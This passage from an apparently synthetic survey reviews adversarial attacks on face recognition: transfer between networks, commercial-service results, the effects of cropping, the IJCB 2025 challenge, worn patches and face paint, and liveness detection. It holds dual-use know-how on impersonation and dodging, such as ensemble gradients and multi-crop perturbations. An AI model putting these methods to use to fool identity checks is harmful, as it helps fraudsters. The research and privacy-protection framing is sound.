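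The geometry is also consistent with this result. With 512 dimensions and a threshold of 0.231, an attack needs to mix about 27 independent directions to reach a typical target, and this attack used 100. At the thresholds of the adversarially trained networks, it would need between 120 and 431. However, this calculation assumes that embeddings are evenly spread, and the embeddings of these networks are bunched together.

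Kim, Paik and colleagues suggest that the adversarially trained networks also resisted the attack because their similarity scores are distributed very differently from those of the attacker's own network, so using the scores misdirects the attack. The last two columns support this, since using the scores made the attack less successful on all four of these networks and much more successful on the certified one. The certified network may also have been easier to attack because it was trained on MS1MV3, the same collection used to train the attacker's inverse network.

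The adversarially trained networks' resistance also depends on thresholds at which they reject about half or more of their genuine users. At their most accurate thresholds, the attack without scores succeeded in 4% to 40% of cases on three of them and in 47% to 83% on the fourth, which accepted 17% of strangers even without an attack. On the certified network, the attack succeeded in 32% to 67% of cases, at a threshold where the network accepted 3.2% of strangers.

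## How far the weakness reaches systems in use

Most of the results so far assume that the attacker has the network's weights and controls every pixel the network receives. A working system, however, keeps its weights secret, takes its own photographs, crops and resizes them, and may check that a live person is in front of the camera. Experiments show that these obstacles stop some attacks and barely affect others. An attack's success depends largely on how the picture reaches the network and whether the attacker wants to avoid being recognized or to impersonate someone.

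### Why perturbations transfer between face networks

An attacker without the target's weights can compute a perturbation on another network and rely on transfer. Two face networks can assign completely different numbers to the same photograph and still agree on which photographs are similar. Multiplying all of a network's embeddings by one rotation matrix Q, for example, changes the numbers but not the similarities:

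(Qf(a)) · (Qf(b)) = f(a) · f(b)

An impersonation attack tries to raise the similarity between the embeddings of an altered photograph and a target photograph. Rotating the embedding space doesn't change that similarity. The attack transfers from one network to another if the same pixel changes raise the similarity in both.

Zhong and Deng (2020), in *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attack against Deep Face Recognition*, compared attacks on the embedding with attacks on the class label. The label attacks pushed a photograph towards whatever name the first network's classifier gave the target. The embedding attacks transferred better in all twelve combinations of four training sets. From a network trained on VGGFace2 to one trained on CASIA-WebFace, for example, they succeeded 66.0% of the time, compared with 31.9% for the label attacks. Zhong and Deng suggest that the label attacks did worse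 because they had no accurate labels to aim at, and because the classifiers' very large number of classes made the networks less alike in their labels than in their embeddings.

A simple model shows why attackers do better with several networks. Suppose each network's gradient, scaled to length one, is the sum of a part that all networks share and a part of its own, and that these parts are all at right angles to one another. If the shared part accounts for a tenth of the squared length, the gradients of any two networks have a cosine of 0.1. Averaging the gradients of K networks keeps the shared part and shrinks the rest. The cosine between this average and the gradient of a new network is

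0.1 / √(0.1 + 0.9/K)

This is 0.16 for three networks and approaches 0.32 as K grows. In the earlier example, an attack needed 0.62 colour steps per value on the attacker's own network and about 6 on an unseen one. Averaging over three networks would reduce the 6 to about 4, and averaging over very many would reduce it to about 2.

Randomly varying the picture or the network during the calculation has a similar effect, and Zhong and Deng did both. Their perturbations became less effective on the original network and more effective on others, as expected if the perturbations relied less on details specific to that network.

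### Measured transfer rates

Zhong and Deng tried to impersonate 100 people with photographs of 100 others, changing the photographs by at most 10 colour steps and using a threshold that accepted one stranger in 1,000. In each experiment, the attacker's network and the target differed in only one way. The improved attack adds the random variation and smooths the gradient from step to step.

| Difference between the two networks | Basic attack | Improved attack |
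|---|---|---|
| Training photographs | 5.0–66.0% | 64.0–96.8% |
| Training loss | 6.4–61.3% | 82.3–98.3% |
| Architecture | 4.2–52.1% | 64.8–99.7% |

Attacks transfer somewhat better between networks trained with similar losses. Basic attacks computed on the ArcFace network fooled the CosFace network in 16.9% of cases, compared with 6.4% for the softmax network and 7.9% for the triplet network. But attacks computed on the triplet network transferred best, with success rates of 61.3% on ArcFace and 57.8% on CosFace. In RobFR, perturbations had transferred worst from FaceNet, which also uses the triplet loss but has a different architecture from the others, so the poor transfer was probably due to the architecture.

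Zhong and Deng also altered 4,069 photographs in LFW, chosen to affect as many of the test pairs as possible, and submitted the pairs to four commercial services. They used no feedback from the services. The services' accuracy fell from 97.0–99.5% to 69.3–73.9%, where guessing would give 50%. They lost 23 to 30 percentage points, while five open networks lost 28 to 49, so secret weights and unknown preprocessing gave only modest protection. The result also supports the view that different networks rely on the same cues to identify people, because the services almost certainly differed from the attackers' networks in both architecture and training photographs. However, the services have probably changed their models since 2020.

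A stricter threshold makes attacks less successful, but not always by much. Against one of these services, an attack computed on three networks succeeded in 88.4% of cases when the false match rate was one in 1,000 and in 73.7% when it was one in 100,000. Raising the threshold on Amazon's service had a much larger effect on the artificial faces made by Kim, Paik and colleagues.

More recently, in *Adv-TGD*, Ahmadieh and Karimian (2026) attacked each of four face networks by using the other three, with 1,000 pairs of people from each of two photograph collections. On average, a noise attack from 2019 succeeded in 41.4% of cases, one from 2024 in 69.6%, and their own method, which redraws the face with an image generator, in 85.9%. Their method's success rate was lowest on FaceNet, at 63.4%, and at least 88.8% on each of the other three.

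These rates are high partly because the threshold was loose. Ahmadieh and Karimian set it to accept one stranger in 100, and the networks accepted 4.3% of the source photographs before any alteration. The redrawn faces also differ from the originals by roughly 10 colour steps per value (root mean square), about 16 times the change made by a typical white-box impersonation attack on RobFR's ArcFace network. The method adjusts features such as the jawline and the shape of the eyes to match the target, so some of its success may come from a resemblance that people could also see.

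### The effect of cropping and resizing

In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) used the same ArcFace network for the attack and the target to isolate the effect of face detection, cropping and resizing. They ran three dodging attacks on 3,000 photographs of 300 celebrities, with seven face detectors and four resizing methods.

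When the attacker and the system used the same detector, at least 99% of attacks succeeded. With different detectors, the rate could fall as low as 22%, though it never fell below 98% among three detectors that cropped faces similarly. Croft and colleagues found that a different crop changes which parts of the face the network relies on, so a perturbation computed for one crop may be in the wrong place for another. The resizing method made little difference.

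The perturbation can also shift the face detector's crop. When Croft and colleagues ran the same detector again on the altered photographs, its boxes overlapped the original ones by 93% to 94%. For one attack, this shift partly reversed the effect, raising the average cosine between the embeddings of the original and altered photographs from −0.58 to −0.30.

The fall to 22% probably overstates the protection against dodging. Croft and colleagues set each threshold to accept 5% of strangers, so an altered photograph had to move very far from the original to avoid a match. A secure system would use a stricter threshold, which is easier to dodge. A stricter threshold would also make impersonation harder, though they did not test impersonation.

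Attackers who don't know which crop a system uses can also compute the perturbation over several possible crops. In the combination where the three attacks had succeeded in 66%, 69% and 84% of cases, this raised the rates to about 90%.

### The IJCB 2025 challenge

The 2025 challenge that Tremoço and colleagues ran at the International Joint Conference on Biometrics (IJCB) had two tracks. In the detection track, entrants had to tell altered photographs from clean ones, and in the resilience track they had to recognise people despite the alterations.

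The organisers gave entrants photographs altered by ten attack methods, but tested the entrants with four methods on a private set of good-quality photographs similar to those in visa applications. One of the four, a gradient attack confined to small patches, was among the ten. The other three were new to the entrants: another gradient attack, a grid of black lines drawn over the face, and an attack that corrupted the most significant bits of the pixel values. The private set contained 44,000 dodging attacks and 220,000 impersonation attacks.

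The detection track gave these results:

| Entry | Attacks missed | Clean photographs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BioLab, first entry (winner) | 0.19% | 3.47% |
| BioLab, second entry | 0.16% | 16.98% |
| Team-Roma | 8.73% | 0.43% |
| Polish Samurai | 0.49% | 15.21% |
| SaeidUCC | 100% | 0% |

The winning team trained a small convolutional network to recognise each of the ten known attacks separately, then added up the ten scores. The best detectors caught nearly all the gradient attacks, including the new one, and had most trouble with the black grid.

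Even the winner's false alarm rate would be a problem in practice. If one photograph in 10,000 were altered, the detector would flag about 347 clean photographs for every attack it caught. The organisers made the attacks without trying to evade the detectors. An adaptive attacker could include the detector's score in the objective and try to fool both networks at once.

In the resilience track, the organisers scored each entry by

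(1 − equal error rate) × (1 − attack success rate)

The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common. Team-Roma won with a score of 0.51, using a FaceNet network and blurring each photograph first. Two entries that used a transformer to restore the photograph before recognition scored 0.42, and an adversarially trained network scored 0.24.

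The two crudest attacks caused most of the damage to the winner. The black grid succeeded in 71.1% of dodging attempts and the corrupted bits in 81.8%, far more than either gradient attack. Both alterations are easy to see and use no knowledge of a network, so they resemble poor image quality more than adversarial examples. The low scores therefore overstate the danger from small perturbations.

They also provide little evidence about the best commercial systems, because Team-Roma's network had an equal error rate of 4.1% on the unaltered photographs, far worse than the leading algorithms in NIST's tests.

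### Attacks worn on the face

An attacker standing in front of a camera can't set individual pixels and has to rely on a physical pattern, which usually covers only part of the face. Light, distance and the angle of the head all change how the pattern appears. However, the pattern doesn't have to be invisible.

Mahmood Sharif and colleagues (2016) computed patterns confined to eyeglass frames and used them both to dodge recognition and to impersonate other people. Zhong and Deng call this the first gradient-based attack on deep face networks. Sharif and colleagues had full access to the networks they attacked.

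In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) designed a forehead patch for dodging that works for different wearers, using only the similarity scores of an ArcFace network. Ten people wore the patch in 60-second videos, indoors and in daylight, while walking towards the camera and moving their heads by up to 15°. The researchers added ten photographs of each participant to LFW and to another celebrity collection, then searched both for matches to each video frame. ArcFace misidentified the wearer in 63% to 72% of frames. FaceNet, which the researchers had not used to design the patch, misidentified the wearer in 92% to 99%.

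The FaceNet result is weaker evidence of transfer than it appears, because FaceNet is easy to confuse by covering the forehead. On digital photographs from LFW, it failed in 68.2% of cases with a piece of another person's forehead as the patch and in 86.4% with the designed patch. For ArcFace, the figures were 5.7% and 80.7%, so the patch's design accounted for nearly all of the effect.

ArcFace still recognised the wearer in about a third of the video frames, so a surveillance system that searches every frame would probably identify most wearers within a minute.

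In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) first used an image generator to simulate painted patterns on existing photographs. They then tested real paint on 20 people, taking 1,120 photographs in five poses and at two distances. The table shows how accurately, on average, ten face networks matched photographs of the same person.

| Pattern | Simulated paint | Real paint |
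|---|---|---|
| None | about 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Random | 88.0% | 94.9% |
| Optimised, limited colours | 69.3% | 82.8% |
| Optimised, any colours | 26.2% | 80.2% |

The simulation ranked the patterns correctly but greatly exaggerated their effect. The most effective pattern reduced the accuracy of two FaceNet networks to 49% and 55% on real faces, while all three transformers stayed above 90%. Borsukiewicz and colleagues conclude that transformers are more robust than convolutional networks. But two other convolutional networks scored 95.0% and 97.2% on real faces, higher than any of the transformers, so the type of network can't fully explain the difference.

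Borsukiewicz and colleagues tested under conditions that favoured recognition. They took all of a person's photographs on the same day under consistent lighting, and tuned the thresholds to that day's unpainted photographs. The paint still lowered the similarity scores noticeably, and an old or badly lit reference photograph would leave a smaller margin above the threshold. Several participants reported that their phones would not unlock while they wore an optimised pattern, and the researchers attribute this to a strict threshold.

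### What liveness detection checks

Liveness detection, also called presentation attack detection, checks whether the camera is facing a living person or a printout, a screen or a mask. *Ghost Attack* (Fitzsimmons and Czajka, 2026) describes detectors that look for unusual textures and noise, or for signs of life such as blinking and moving on request. Other detectors estimate depth.

Liveness detectors check for signs of a live person, such as blinking on request and a face of normal depth, but these signs don't show who the person is. Someone wearing a patch or face paint still has them, so a perfect liveness detector would let that person through, although a real one might react to the unusual texture.

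Liveness detection also depends on a trusted camera. It offers no protection when a system accepts uploaded photographs or searches pictures from the web, because no live face was ever in front of the system. Attackers can also control the pixels most precisely in these cases. At a supervised border gate, an attacker can introduce an invisible digital perturbation only by altering the data between the camera and the network. The view that ordinary safeguards block most attacks is therefore strongest at supervised gates and weakest for uploaded photographs.

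Fitzsimmons and Czajka tried to fool face networks and liveness detectors at the same time by projecting an image of a second person's face over the first. Three detectors accepted between 80% and 96% of the attacked frames as live. But the first person's face was a picture on a laptop screen, and the detectors accepted 90% to 95% of these pictures even without the projection. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how the attack would work on a living person.

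The face matching results show why counting single frames can mislead. At a false match rate of one in 100, an AdaFace network matched 5.5% of frames to the wrong person, but 22% of videos contained at least one such frame. For ArcFace, the figures were 13.7% and 81%, although nearly all of its false matches were to a third person and none were to the intended target. A system that unlocks on a single matching frame gives an attacker many attempts in a few seconds.

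### Official tests and real incidents

According to Tremoço and colleagues, NIST's face evaluations cover presentation attacks, which take place in front of the camera, but do not explicitly address adversarial perturbations. Established test methods also focus on presentation attacks or on morphs, which are blends of two people's photographs. Fitzsimmons and Czajka followed the international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 for presentation attacks, along with testing requirements from the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards. They used ISO/IEC 20059 for morphs. A presentation attack test could include a worn patch, but a digital perturbation would need a separate test. Academic benchmarks such as RobFR provide one, mostly for open research networks.

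Reports of fooled face systems can involve very different attacks. A realistic mask, a replayed video or a deepfake usually works because it looks like the target. The network correctly scores the faces as similar, so making it less sensitive to small perturbations would not help. The system has to detect that the face is not live or that the image is generated. An adversarial example exploits the network itself, and the altered face may look nothing like the target. Kilany and Mahfouz list eyeglasses as spoofs, alongside masks and replayed videos, so an incident labelled "spoofing" could involve either kind of attack.

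The success rates of adversarial attacks come from researchers' experiments. They show what is possible, but they can't be used to estimate how often criminals have attacked working systems this way.

### Dodging to protect privacy

Some people want to dodge face recognition for lawful reasons. Croft and colleagues present dodging as a way to keep strangers from identifying people in their online photographs, and one of the attacks they tested, LowKey, was made for social media users. Borsukiewicz and colleagues designed their face paint for occasions such as legal protests and parades.

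Imperfect transfer is a bigger problem for these users than for a fraudster, who needs to fool only one system once and can often try again. Someone who posts an altered photograph has to fool every system that may ever search it, including ones that don't exist yet, and cannot improve the copies that others have already saved. Even a 90% success rate would leave one photograph in ten open to a match, and a single match can be enough to identify a person.

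Borsukiewicz and colleagues acknowledge that covering the face gives simpler and stronger anonymity than paint. They see the paint as a way to make mass surveillance more expensive.
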